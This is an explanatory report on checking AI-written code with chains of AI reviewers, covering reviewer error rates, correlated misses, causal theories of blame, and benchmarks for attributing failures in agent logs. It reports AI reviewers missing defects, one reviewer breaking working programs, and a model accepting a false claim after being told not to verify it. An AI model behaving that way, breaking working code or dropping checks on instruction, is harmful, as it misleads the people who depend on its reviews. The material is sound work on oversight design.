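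Reviews from two Claude sessions together found 64 errors, while one Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85. Using two different models may not explain all of that gain, because GPT-5.4 was also a stronger reviewer than Claude in this test. On the 29 pieces where a comparison was possible, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that was not statistically significant.

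The exact percentages may be inaccurate because a program identified which errors a reviewer had found, partly by matching Korean keywords, and many of Claude's reviews were in English. The three Claude runs also varied widely, finding 56, 37 and 29 errors.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied errors that models made naturally. Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.5) each wrote solutions to 116 programming-contest problems. Each model then reviewed its own drafts and the other's without running any code. Hidden tests determined whether the final program worked.

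| Writer | Reviewer | Failing drafts | Repaired | Still failing | Working drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Claude | 33 | 26 | 7 | 5 |
| Codex | Codex | 33 | 21 | 12 | 6 |
| Claude | Claude | 10 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Claude | Codex | 10 | 3 | 7 | 13 |

When reviewing Codex's drafts, Claude left 21% of the failures unfixed, while Codex left 36%. For Claude's drafts, both reviewers left 7 of the 10 failures unfixed, and Codex also broke 13 working programs. Claude was the stronger programmer in this test, so the results may reflect its greater skill more than any benefit from using a different model as the reviewer. The reviewers had to return a complete program, so they could break working code. A reviewer that could only object would have raised false alarms instead.

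Reviewers can miss errors even when they know what kind to look for. *Broken by Default* (2026) asked models to look for security flaws in code that they had written and that a formal proof had shown to be vulnerable. The models missed 19 of 89 cases, or 21%. The 20% miss rate in the worked example is therefore plausible for at least one narrow kind of review.

### Who seems to have made the claim

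A model may also judge the same error differently depending on where it appears in a conversation. The model receives the conversation as messages labelled as coming from the user, a tool or the model itself. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) put an identical wrong claim in the model's own earlier reasoning, a user's message, a tool's reply or a stored memory, then asked the model to audit its reasoning.

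Moving the claim outside the model's own reasoning made the model much more likely to name and reject it. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and subject, at least one label that placed the claim elsewhere produced a statistically significant increase, and the best label in each added between 23 and 93 percentage points. Each combination used only about 30 tasks, selected because the model had failed to correct the claim unprompted. Final answers barely changed, because the models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the error. In a chain, a silent correction gives a gate no objection to act on and leaves little in the trace for an investigator to find.

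An instruction can override the label. When the wrong claim appeared as a stored memory, one model adopted it in 3.3% of cases, but in 70% after Chen and colleagues added a sentence telling it to treat the memory as true and not to verify it. The task was arithmetic, but the result is a reason not to tell an AI reviewer that an earlier stage has confirmed something the reviewer should check.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found a related effect in code review. Models wrote patches for real software problems and then rated whether they were correct. In a fresh conversation, they rated a working patch above a failing one about 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the model rated the patch later in the conversation where it had written it, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in the same reply. Telling a model that it had written the patch did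 not cause the effect on its own. Chains that give the reviewer a fresh conversation, as Anthropic's does, should avoid much of this problem.

The evidence does not show that models generally favour their own work. *Style, Not Self* (2026) reports one clear case, in which Claude Haiku preferred its own code to DeepSeek's, but no preference was statistically significant after the researchers standardised the code's surface style. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) tested whether four models resisted program-verified corrections to their own drafts, and found weak or no self-preference.

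A fresh conversation does not give the reviewer new knowledge, however. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models check wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had produced them. After adjusting for lenient reviewers and easily accepted errors, they found that a model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own. Hiding the answer and asking the model to solve the question again helped little, because it repeated the error in 79% of cases. These were small models working with images, so the numbers may not carry over to code, but they show how a model can repeat a mistake when nothing in the conversation points towards it.

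### Missing context and inherited errors

Even if the shop's reviewers had been different models from different companies, they could still have missed the repeated charges, because both read only the changed lines and a description of them. Better context can therefore help several stages at once, as Anthropic concluded about its own reviewers after the caching bug.

Sometimes the problem is in the code that a stage starts from. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, each under three ways of managing its context, on 100 sequences of related bugs (304 bugs in all) from 54 real software projects. When an agent started each bug with all the earlier bugs correctly fixed, the average success rate per bug was 58.9%. When it had to build on its own earlier fixes, good or bad, the rate fell to 36.5%. Letting the agent keep its earlier conversation made almost no difference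 (36.9%).

The later bugs were not harder in themselves. When given correct earlier fixes, GPT-5.5 solved 61% of the first bugs in a sequence, 70% of the second and 76% of the third. When it worked from its own earlier fixes, it solved 63%, 41% and 28%.

Jin and colleagues examined 663 failures on later bugs. In 318 of them (48%), the agent had solved the same bug when it started from correct code, so they attribute those failures to the inherited code. That share may be somewhat too high, since an agent that solves a bug only some of the time could pass one run and fail the other by chance. Where they could trace a failure to a single shared file, the earlier agent had usually changed too little. In one sequence, the right fix spanned five files, but the agent edited only the two that the bug report named. A later test then failed even though the agent had correctly edited the file that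 the new bug concerned.

An investigator who looked only at the last change in that sequence would blame sound work. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, describe how, in general, an early mistake can spread through later steps and become visible only at the end, which obscures the step responsible. *SWE-Chain* (2026) also tested agents on successive changes to the same software, and they completed 44.8% of the required upgrades on average. Unlike the comparison in ChainSWE, that figure does not separate inherited faults from the difficulty of the work.

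Some checks fail because an agent skips them or stops too early. MAST, a taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems that Cemri and colleagues published in 2025, includes such verification failures. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) report that MAST has 14 failure modes derived from 150 traces, and that Cemri and colleagues noted that verification failures "appear frequently even in successful runs". A skipped check in the trace of a failed run is therefore weak evidence about the cause. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue more generally that labels assigned by reading a finished trace cannot distinguish what caused a failure from what merely accompanied it.

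### The Swiss cheese model

The usual argument for adding checks comes from accident research. The psychologist James Reason compared an organisation's defences, such as inspections and alarms, to slices of Swiss cheese, where the holes are weaknesses. A hazard does harm only when the holes in all the slices line up. Some holes come from active failures, which are mistakes by people doing the work. Others come from latent conditions, such as poor design or too few staff, which may exist for years before they contribute to an accident.

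The calculation that gave 2 escapes assumes that the slices in the Swiss cheese model are independent, so each extra slice makes an accident much less likely. Many people read the model this way. In Song's experiment, however, 65 errors passed both reviewers, compared with about 54 expected if the reviewers had missed errors independently. The second reviewer still found 29 errors that the first had missed.

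A harder problem for the picture of separate slices is that one stage can change the next. Earlier fixes in ChainSWE made later bugs harder to solve, and an instruction to trust a stored memory made a model far more likely to accept a false claim. The picture also doesn't account for a slice that creates new hazards, as Codex did when it broke 13 of Claude's working programs.

This evidence counts less against Reason's own account than against the popular version, because in his account a latent condition can weaken several defences at once. The shop's reviewers shared such a condition, their narrow view of the code. The model is useful for prompting a search for such conditions, but it gives no way to estimate how often defences will fail together. To estimate that, an organisation has to measure how its reviewers perform on the same errors.

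### What makes a second check more useful

Using a different model as the second reviewer is a reasonable starting point, but it works only if that model is good enough. In Song's tests, the cheaper and weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better overall than Claude reviewing its own work. The best choice may also depend on the material. A fresh Claude session scored 40.7% on code, on a measure that combines the share of errors found with the share of objections that were right. That was higher than any other model, but all the other models scored higher than Claude on documents. Song did not test these differences for statistical significance, so a company has reason to run its own comparison rather than choose a model from these results.

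Running the code can provide evidence that rereading it cannot. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) compared ways for three models to correct their own programs. Using test results was the only method that reliably improved accuracy for all three. Asking the models to revise when they seemed uncertain made the results worse in every configuration, by 3 to 10 percentage points. Tests can still depend on the same wrong assumption a reviewer made, as the shop's did when its simulated payment company never took the first payment. A test written by someone who knew how the real company behaved would have been a more independent check.

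A narrower question can also help. Jin and colleagues checked answers about medical images by identifying one visible detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from a rival, rather than asking a model whether the answer was right. A fresh session then looked for that detail without seeing either answer. This caught 24% of the wrong answers that the model had previously accepted, but it also overturned 12% of the correct ones. A code reviewer could similarly ask whether a payment company would charge a card twice if it received the same request again, which is easier to settle than whether twelve lines of code look sound. But a person or an earlier stage has to identify that question first.

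### Looking for the shared condition

Correlated errors can make a stage-by-stage investigation misleading. Suppose the reviewers in the worked example work in sequence, so that the second sees only what the first has approved. The second receives 10 defects and misses 7, so its miss rate appears to be 70%. A manager might decide that it is much worse than the first and replace it, although it would have missed only 20% of the defects if it had seen all 50. A replacement that misses the same kinds of error would do no better.

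To avoid this mistake, an organisation needs both reviewers' verdicts on the same set of defects, including those that only one of them caught. Chains that run reviewers in parallel can record both verdicts automatically. If the reviewers run in sequence, engineers can also send the second reviewer a sample of the changes that the first one rejected.

Looking beyond individual stages could also prevent more escapes. In the example, halving the first reviewer's miss rate would reduce escapes from 7 to 3.5, if the second reviewer still missed 70% of what remained. Making the two reviewers' misses independent would reduce escapes to 2 without improving either reviewer's overall miss rate. No real change is likely to remove all of the correlation, but giving the reviewers context they both lack could improve their individual and combined results.

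Evidence from generated code also suggests that the request can matter more than the model. *SPLASH* (2026) examined 14,495 programs that worked but were insecure. In 86% of cases, every other attempt by the same model at the same task under the same settings was also insecure. The task accounted for 57% of the variation in whether code was insecure, and the choice of model for only 6%. The model still matters, since 6% to 8% of the code from the most recent commercial models was insecure, compared with 24% to 60% for the open models. But a company that keeps finding the same vulnerability in code from several models should examine what its request asks for and what it leaves out.

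At the shop, the evidence suggests that both reviewers missed the error because they saw only the twelve changed lines. An investigator could test this by also showing each of them the checkout code. If both then flagged the error, giving the reviewers more context would be a better fix than changing either one. If only one flagged it, the other would have a weakness of its own. If neither did, the shop would need to look for another explanation before paying for a third reviewer.

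## Which stage is the cause when any of them could have stopped the error?

Investigators with a complete trace can agree about everything that happened and still disagree about which stage caused the escape, because people use the word "cause" for several relations between events. An invented example helps distinguish them. A generator writes a change that contains a defect. Three reviewers examine the change in turn, without seeing each other's verdicts, and all three approve it. The gate then counts the verdicts and releases any change with at least two approvals, so the defect takes effect.

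In symbols, let G be 1 if the generator inserts a defect and 0 if it doesn't. Let A₁, A₂ and A₃ each be 1 if that reviewer approves and 0 if it objects. Then:

escape = 1 if G = 1 and A₁ + A₂ + A₃ ≥ 2; otherwise escape = 0

### The but-for test

An event is a but-for cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) describes this as perhaps the most widely used test of causation in injury cases and traces the idea back at least to David Hume in 1748. The generator's mistake is a but-for cause, because without it there would have been no defect to release. The first reviewer's approval is not, because the other two approvals would have released the change anyway. The same is true of the second and third reviewers' approvals. Yet if any two reviewers had objected, the gate would have blocked the change.

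So the test clears each reviewer because the other two made the same mistake. Courts do not generally accept this result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* discusses the same arrangement, in which any two of three factors are enough to cause the harm, and reports that the law imposes liability even though no single factor was necessary.

The test has a related problem when one event causes the outcome before another can. Suppose the gate releases the change as soon as it has two approvals, and the third reviewer's approval arrives an hour later. The third approval contributed nothing, but the first still fails the but-for test, because without it the change would have been released when the third arrived. Halpern uses a story about two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Most people say that Suzy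 broke the bottle, even though Billy's rock would have broken it a moment later.

In other cases the test finds too many causes. At the shop, one open objection was enough to block the change, so each AI reviewer's silence was a but-for cause of the double charges, as were the engineer's request and the payment company's slow replies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that timber in Scotland and Henry VIII's obesity were probably both necessary for England's defeat of the Spanish Armada. The legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré tried to separate causes from background conditions. They thought common sense draws this line according to the context and the question under investigation, as G'sell (2016) explains in *Causation, Counterfactuals and Probabilities in Philosophy and Legal Thinking*. The payment company's slowness is background for someone repairing the shop's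 code, but it could be the cause for someone deciding whether to change payment companies.

A but-for claim also depends on what the investigator imagines happening instead. "Without the first approval" could mean that the reviewer objected, or that it returned no verdict and the gate called in a fourth reviewer. The answer can also change if the reviewers influence each other. Suppose the second reviewer can see the first verdict and tends to follow it. If the first had objected, the second would have objected too, leaving only one approval, so the first approval would be a but-for cause after all.

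### A necessary part of a sufficient set

One repair is the NESS test (necessary element of a sufficient set), which Hart and Honoré first described and Richard Wright developed. Under this test, an event is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the harm and would not have been sufficient without it. The defect and the first two approvals form such a set. Without the first approval, the defect and the one remaining approval would not be enough, so the first approval is a cause. The same argument applies to each of the other approvals. The generator's mistake is also a cause, because no set is sufficient without it.

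This matches what most people would say about the example, but the test depends heavily on what "sufficient" means. The defect, the first approval and the approval that arrived an hour late look like a sufficient set, so the late approval looks like a cause. A defender of the test would reply that the set also needs the condition that the gate had not yet released the change, and this condition was false.

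Wright gave a similar reply about a woman who drinks poisoned tea and is shot dead before the poison works. The poison would have been a cause only if she had been alive when it took effect. Halpern objects that poisoning the tea and drinking it already seem sufficient for death without the extra condition, since the woman dies either way. He thinks the test needs a formal definition of sufficiency. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, offers six such definitions and combines each with two readings of "necessary" to get twelve definitions of causation. He recommends one of the twelve, but also argues that testing definitions against puzzle cases has not, by itself, produced a consensus.

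### Actual causation

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl kept the but-for test but allowed the investigator to apply it in altered circumstances. The investigator first writes down the relevant events as variables, with equations for how each depends on the others, like the one above. An event is then an actual cause of the harm if it meets three conditions:

1. The event and the harm both happened.
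2. There is some setting of the other variables in which the harm depends on the event. The event must still produce the harm in that setting, even if the investigator puts any of the steps between the two back to their actual values.
3. The event contains no irrelevant parts. "The reviewer approved and the server was in Dublin" is not a cause if the approval alone would do.

To test whether the first approval is a cause, suppose the third reviewer had objected. The change would still have escaped with two approvals, but if the first reviewer had also objected, it would have had only one and been stopped. The first approval is therefore an actual cause, and the same reasoning applies to the other two. The generator's mistake counts as an actual cause even with the reviewers' decisions left as they were.

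The second half of condition 2 rules out the late approval as a cause. For that approval to matter, an investigator has to imagine that an earlier reviewer objected. But in the actual run, the gate never counted the late approval. When the investigator restores that fact in the imagined run, only one approval counts and the defect doesn't escape.

This works only if the model includes a variable for whether the gate counted the third approval. Halpern concludes more generally that an investigator who argues that one event rather than another was the cause needs a variable that differs between the two accounts. In a court case, that variable might be which side of the body a bullet entered. In a chain, it could be when the gate opened, and if the trace doesn't record that time, it may be impossible to tell which event was the cause.

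The choice of variables matters even more when reviewers share a weakness. Suppose all three reviewers approved because none could see the file that would have exposed the defect, and all three would have objected had they seen it. If an investigator adds this missing context as a variable on which all three approvals depend, it is a but-for cause of the defect's escape, although no single approval is. An investigator who includes only the stages as variables will miss this cause.

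Halpern accepts that the definition gives results only relative to a model and cannot show which model is right. He regards this as an advantage, because people can then argue about which model better represents the world. In practice, the result depends heavily on who chooses the variables. A vendor of reviewers might leave out the reviewers' instructions, and a customer might leave out its own decision to restrict which files the reviewers could read.

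### Two ways to put a number on it

So far an event either is a cause or isn't. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a degree of responsibility:

degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (k + 1)

An event's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the harm depend on the event. An event that is not a cause has degree 0. For example, if a candidate wins all 11 votes in an election, five other voters must switch before any one vote matters, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the result is 6–5, each of the six winning votes already matters and has degree 1.

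Correcting the generator's mistake would have prevented the failure without any other change, so the generator's degree of responsibility is 1. Each reviewer's approval makes a difference only if one other reviewer objects, so k, the number of other changes needed, is 1 and each reviewer's degree is 1/2. The degrees can add up to more than 1, in this case 2.5, because they are not shares of a total.

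The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised to divide the gains from cooperation, does produce shares. The calculation starts with an imagined run in which the code is sound and all three reviewers object. It then adds the four actual events (the mistake and the three approvals) one at a time, in every possible order. In each order, one event changes the result from safe to an escaped error. An event's share is the fraction of orders in which it makes that change.

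The generator's mistake changes the outcome when at least two approvals come before it, that is, when it comes third or fourth. That happens in 12 of the 24 orders, so its share is 1/2. A given approval changes the outcome when the mistake and exactly one other approval come before it. That happens in 4 orders, so each reviewer's share is 1/6.

The two measures respond differently to the gate's rule, as the same four events show under a looser and a stricter gate:

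| Approvals needed for release | Degree of responsibility: generator | Degree of responsibility: each reviewer | Shapley share: generator | Shapley share: each reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 1 | 1/3 | 3/4 | 1/12 |
| Two of three | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

An event's degree of responsibility depends on how close it came to deciding the outcome by itself. Other necessary events do not reduce it, so the generator's degree of responsibility stays at 1 throughout. Shapley shares always add up to 1, so one event's share can rise only if another's falls. The generator's share falls from 3/4 to 1/4 as the gate becomes stricter, although the generator made the same mistake each time.

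That makes Shapley shares suitable for dividing a fixed sum, which is how legal scholars have used them. *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) applies them to people who jointly caused a loss, including cases where no one person's act was necessary. But the shares can reward the wrong behaviour. If the gate requires all three reviewers to approve, and the company adds a fourth that approves everything, the generator's share falls from 1/4 to 1/5. A supplier paying damages for the generator by this formula would owe less each time its customer added a useless check.

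### Two definitions of the failure step

Researchers who build failure-attribution tools usually want one answer per failed run so they can mark a tool right or wrong. The two benchmarks below define that answer differently.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced Who&When, a collection of failed runs by systems of several AI agents. They take a mistake in a failed run, replace it with a correct action and leave everything before it unchanged. They then adjust the later actions "to ensure correctness". If the altered run succeeds, the mistake was a decisive error. When a run contains several, they name the earliest:

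failure step = the earliest step whose correction turns the failed run into a success

In the example, the rule of naming the earliest error selects the generator's step. The clause about later actions changes only which other mistakes are decisive. If the investigator corrects only the first approval, the defect still escapes. But if the later reviewers also act correctly, the gate blocks the change, so the first approval is a decisive error too. So is the second approval, but not the third, because the change already has two approvals by then.

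Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, introduced a second benchmark, TraceElephant, with a definition based on whether the run could still recover:

failure step = the earliest step after which every feasible continuation ends in failure

The reviewers can still block the change after the generator's mistake, and two objections would still block it after the first approval. After the second approval, the third reviewer can no longer block it. By TraceElephant's definition, the second approval is therefore the failure step and the second reviewer is responsible. A tool that named the generator for this run would be wrong by that definition but right by Who&When's.

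The second reviewer did nothing that the other two didn't also do. It is responsible only because it was second in the queue, and changing the order of the reviewers would put the blame on a different one. Small changes to the run have the same effect:

| What happened | Who&When: earliest decisive error | TraceElephant: earliest point of no return |
|---|---|---|
| All three reviewers approved | Generator | Second reviewer |
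| The first reviewer objected and the other two approved | Generator | Third reviewer |
| All three approved, and an engineer then ignored an alarm that came in time to prevent any harm | Generator | Engineer |
| All three approved, and none could have detected the defect with the files it had | Generator | Generator |

Who&When's rule selects the generator in every row, so a company learns which component to repair but nothing about its checks. TraceElephant's rule identifies the last point where the defect could have been stopped, which helps a company decide where to add a check. However, it tends to assign responsibility to whoever comes last. If a company adds a final human approval to its chain, the approver becomes the failure step in every run where they could have stopped the error, no matter how many automated stages missed it first.

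The word "feasible" also needs interpretation, as the last row shows. A reviewer without the right file could still have objected by chance. If that counts as a feasible continuation, the failure step moves back to the second reviewer.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) avoids the question of feasibility by measuring how often the run recovers when the same system tries again. The investigator keeps the run up to a chosen step, has the AI model make that decision again, and reruns everything after it. The failure step is the last one where making the decision again makes a detectable difference to the outcome.

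Suppose each reviewer independently misses 20% of defects like this one. If we keep the first approval and repeat the second and third reviews, the defect escapes 36% of the time, whereas it was certain to escape with the original approvals. Repeating only the third review changes nothing, because the first two approvals are enough to pass the defect, so the failure step is again the second approval. But if all three reviewers lack the same file and always miss the defect, repeating their reviews doesn't help, and the failure step moves back to the generator. If the generator also inserts the defect every time it receives this request, as models usually did with the insecure programs in SPLASH, repeating any step would not prevent the escape. An investigator would then have to look outside the run, at the request or the choice of model.

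### Is failing to object a cause?

In the example, the gate needs approvals before it releases anything. Other gates, like the delay in Meta's RADAR system, release a change unless someone objects. A reviewer who misses a defect at one of these gates has done nothing, and people disagree about whether doing nothing can cause harm.

In the formal model, it makes no difference whether A₁ = 1 means "approved" or "did not object". Halpern accepts that people's omissions can be causes too. A doctor who forgets to give a patient his medicine on Monday is a cause of the patient's still being ill on Tuesday. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, courts hold two culpable people liable when the act of each was enough for the harm, but mostly do not when each merely failed to prevent it and either failure was enough. If courts treated review software the same way, liability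 could depend on whether the software is set to count silence as approval.

A more practical problem is that failures to act are unlimited in number. Halpern supposes that the hospital has 100 doctors, only one of whom was assigned to the patient. The other 99 did not treat him either, so they are causes too if the model includes them. Likewise, every engineer with access to the shop's code failed to object to the twelve lines.

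Halpern's solution adds norms to the model. The investigator ranks possible situations by how normal they are, and may test an event only against situations at least as normal as what actually happened. Doctors normally treat the patients assigned to them and leave other doctors' patients alone. The assigned doctor's omission is therefore a cause, because it would have been more normal for him to give the medicine. The other 99 omissions are not causes, because it would have been less normal for an unassigned doctor to step in than for what happened to occur.

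The same reasoning applies to the shop's reviewers. A retry that charges customers twice is clearly a bug, so the bug reviewer's failure to flag it is a cause. The security reviewer resembles one of the unassigned doctors, unless its instructions were broad enough to cover payment errors. The gate's rule had waived human review, so no engineer other than the one who made the request had any duty to look, which shifts attention from the engineers to the rule.

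TraceElephant's explanation of its definition also takes duties into account. In Chen and colleagues' example, an agent invents a fact and a verifier fails to notice two steps later. They attribute the failure to the verifier because it was expected to catch such errors. The formal definition, however, depends only on feasible continuations. A verifier that could have caught the error but had no instruction to look for it might therefore be responsible under the formal definition but not under the explanation.

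Norms give the investigator a lot of freedom. Halpern concedes that a modeller could reject almost any causal claim by choosing a suitable ranking of what counts as normal, though he thinks law and psychology limit the reasonable choices. In his example, a seat belt that falls below the legal standard can be a cause of a death, but one that meets the standard and breaks in an extreme crash is not.

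The limits are weaker for AI reviewers, because two common sources of norms, a reviewer's instructions and its record, can conflict. Suppose a reviewer is told to find payment errors but misses nearly all of them, and it approves a payment that contains one. The approval is abnormal according to the instructions, so it counts as a cause. But if the investigator takes the norm from the reviewer's record, the approval was normal and is not a cause, and the investigator should examine the decision to rely on that reviewer.

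Wright (2001) argues in *Once More into the Bramble Bush* that whether conduct contributed to a harm is a factual question, separate from whether the conduct was wrongful and how far legal responsibility for its consequences should extend. Separating these questions is also the better practice when investigating a chain. An investigator can first list every approval, omission and condition that contributed, and then say which of them breached a duty and where that duty came from. This lets a reader who thinks the security reviewer should have caught the double charge dispute the reviewer's assigned role without disputing the facts.

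Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which depends on what a person knew before acting. It is the person's degree of responsibility averaged over the situations they thought possible. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one rifle holds a live bullet, and none of the marksmen knows which. The one who fired the live bullet has responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

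Suppose the first reviewer in the chain is a person who approves a change without reading it, knowing that each of the other two reviewers independently misses 20% of defects. If the change has a defect, there is a 32% chance that exactly one of the others will miss it, making the person's approval decisive. There is a 4% chance that both will miss it, making the person's degree of responsibility 1/2. The degree of blame is therefore 0.32 × 1 + 0.04 × 1/2 = 0.34. If only one change in 20 contains a defect, the degree of blame falls to 0.017. It is this low because one careless approval rarely does harm, but that would be a poor excuse for someone who approved every change that way. Chockler and Halpern note that lawyers may care less about what a person knew than about what the person should have known, and their definition works with either.

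### Are the numbers falsely precise?

A figure such as "one-sixth responsible" comes entirely from the gate's rule and the choice of formula, not from a measurement. Halpern calls degree of responsibility "admittedly a naive definition" and suggests alternatives. One is 1/2ᵏ, which still gives each reviewer 1/2 in the example, but would give 1/4 instead of 1/3 if one approval were enough for release. Another depends on how many different changes would make an event decisive. Two of the three possible changes to the other reviewers' verdicts would make the first reviewer's approval decisive, which suggests a figure of 2/3. Together with the Shapley share, these methods give three different numbers for the same approval, and no experiment on the chain could show which is correct.

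The formulas also count every change equally, however likely or unlikely it was. In the example, one changed verdict makes the first approval decisive, whether the other reviewer nearly objected or would almost never have objected. If the other two reviewers are copies of one model that always return the same verdict, they never split, so the first reviewer's verdict never decides the outcome. The standard formula still gives the first reviewer 1/2, unless the investigator rules out a split verdict as too abnormal to consider.

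Defenders can reply that the figure is an exact count, as long as nobody treats it as more than that. A degree of 1/2 means that one other thing had to change before the event became decisive. Halpern also cites experiments suggesting that people assign responsibility in roughly this way, although later work found that they also consider how many routes lead to a situation where the event is decisive. These findings support the definition as a description of ordinary judgment, but they are weaker support for using the result to decide who pays.

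Some comparisons hold under either measure. In all three rows of the earlier table, the generator's number is at least as high as each reviewer's, and the reviewers' numbers equal each other. That equality is a good reason to distrust any report on this example that singles out one reviewer without further justification, such as a duty only that reviewer had.

Degrees of responsibility are also useful before anything goes wrong, and Chockler and Halpern propose them as a measure of how well a system tolerates faults. Suppose all three reviewers in the example correctly object to a defect. Each objection has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 for stopping it, so the chain can tolerate one reviewer's failure but not two. If release required all three approvals, the degree would be 1/3 and the chain could tolerate two failures. A company can compare gates this way, as long as it does not count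 reviewers that fail together as separate protection.

When a payment is required, someone has to choose the amount, and a formula at least makes the assumptions visible. Equal shares for every stage would be just as arbitrary and would ignore the gate's rule. A second article by Ferey and Dehez, *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (2016), addresses the objection that causal shares leave out fault. It shows that a weighted version of the Shapley value corresponds to a two-step process in American legal guidance, which apportions a loss first by causation and then by responsibility. The formula cannot supply the weights, which have to come from a judgment about who breached which duty.

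## Can an AI model find the responsible stage by reading the log?

After an incident, an organisation can give the trace, which researchers usually call a log, to an AI model and ask which stage went wrong. Researchers score the model on whether it names the right agent and the exact step where that agent made its mistake. On the test that most of this research uses, recent models that read the log directly name the right agent in 57% to 82% of failed runs and the right step in 25% to 52%. Researchers disagree about whether such scores understate or overstate the models' ability.

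### Three ways to read a log

Zhang and colleagues compared three procedures when they introduced that test, Who&When, in 2025. Suppose a 32-step run fails because of an error at step 20. The simplest procedure is to give the model the whole log at once and ask which agent made the error and at which step. The model can see how the run ended, but it has to find the original mistake in a long log where later steps repeat it and build on it.

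Reading step by step, the model sees one more step at a time and stops at the first one it judges to be the decisive error. It can't see later steps, so it has to predict whether a small flaw will matter. False alarms accumulate across steps, so a model that wrongly flags 3% of harmless steps has a 44% chance of stopping before it reaches step 20.

In a binary search, the model predicts which half of the log contains the error, then repeats this on the chosen half until one step remains. Five predictions are enough for 32 steps, but a single wrong one rules out the step with the error. A model that chooses the correct half 80% of the time would find the step in only 33% of runs.

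*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports how the procedures compare on the short logs in Who&When. Reading the whole log at once found the right agent in 61.1% of runs and the right step in 13.5%. Reading step by step found the right agent less often (39.7%) but the right step more often (27.4%). On long logs, it also used about four times as many tokens, roughly 88,000 per failure against 22,000.

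### From guessing to about half

Who&When contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems. In 126 of the runs, software assembled the team of agents, and the logs have about nine steps each. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a team of agents that people designed, and have up to 130 steps. The tasks are general research questions, such as which gyms lie within five miles of a museum. Expert annotators spent about 84 hours labelling the logs. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled the final labels by consensus.

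In Zhang and colleagues' original tests, the best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the responsible agent and 14.2% for identifying the step. The step accuracy is no better than guessing, since a random choice finds the right step in 19.1% of the short logs and 4.2% of the long ones, or about 14% overall.

Newer models do much better without any special method. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The models found the right step in 43% to 52% of the short logs and 25% to 39% of the long ones. The ranking of the five means little, because the percentages for long logs imply a sample of only 28, in which the best and worst models differed by four logs.

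Other researchers have tried to improve the procedure instead of the model. In CHIEF, a method by Wang and colleagues, a model turns the log into a graph of causes before looking for the error. The model divides the run into subtasks and records which step used information from which earlier step. It then writes down what each subtask should have achieved and works backwards from the end, looking for subtasks, agents and steps that fell short. Finally, it rules out candidates that only passed on an earlier mistake, and mistakes that a later step corrected. If one agent invents a fact and another uses it in a calculation, the method should identify the invention as the error. With the graph alone, accuracy at finding the responsible agent in long logs fell from 50.0% to 37.9%. Adding the backward search and the final screening raised it to 77.6%.

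*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes EMFA, a method that starts at the step where the failure became visible and traces back through the information behind it. EMFA then works forward, labeling each place where an error was introduced, carried along, changed or corrected. It separately looks for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing without progress, which can happen without any error passing from one step to the next. Without the search for loops, step accuracy on short logs fell from 50.0% to 33.3%. The method ends with at most four candidates, and a model judges, without rerunning the system, whether correcting each one would have prevented the failure.

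The table gives accuracy on Who&When in per cent. Some methods receive the correct answer to the task that the agents failed, which makes the search easier.

| Method | Model | Short logs: agent | Short logs: step | Long logs: agent | Long logs: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | None | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| Direct reading | GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1 | 52.4 | 67.9 | 35.7 |
| Direct reading | Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9 | 46.0 | 78.6 | 39.3 |
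| Direct reading | Claude Opus 5 | 66.7 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 35.7 |
| CHIEF, with the correct answer | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 76.8 | 52.0 | 77.6 | 29.3 |
| CHIEF, without it | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.8 | 45.6 | 72.4 | 29.3 |
| EMFA, without it | GPT-4o | 66.7 | 50.0 | 74.1 | 32.8 |

GPT-4o is by far the oldest model in the table, but with EMFA it finds the step about as often as the newest models do by direct reading. An elaborate procedure seems to make up for a weaker model. It is less clear that the procedure would help a stronger model as much, because EMFA did worse with all three other models Liao and colleagues tried, including the newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash. So a company that adopts one of these methods should test it with the model it plans to use.

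### What the log leaves out

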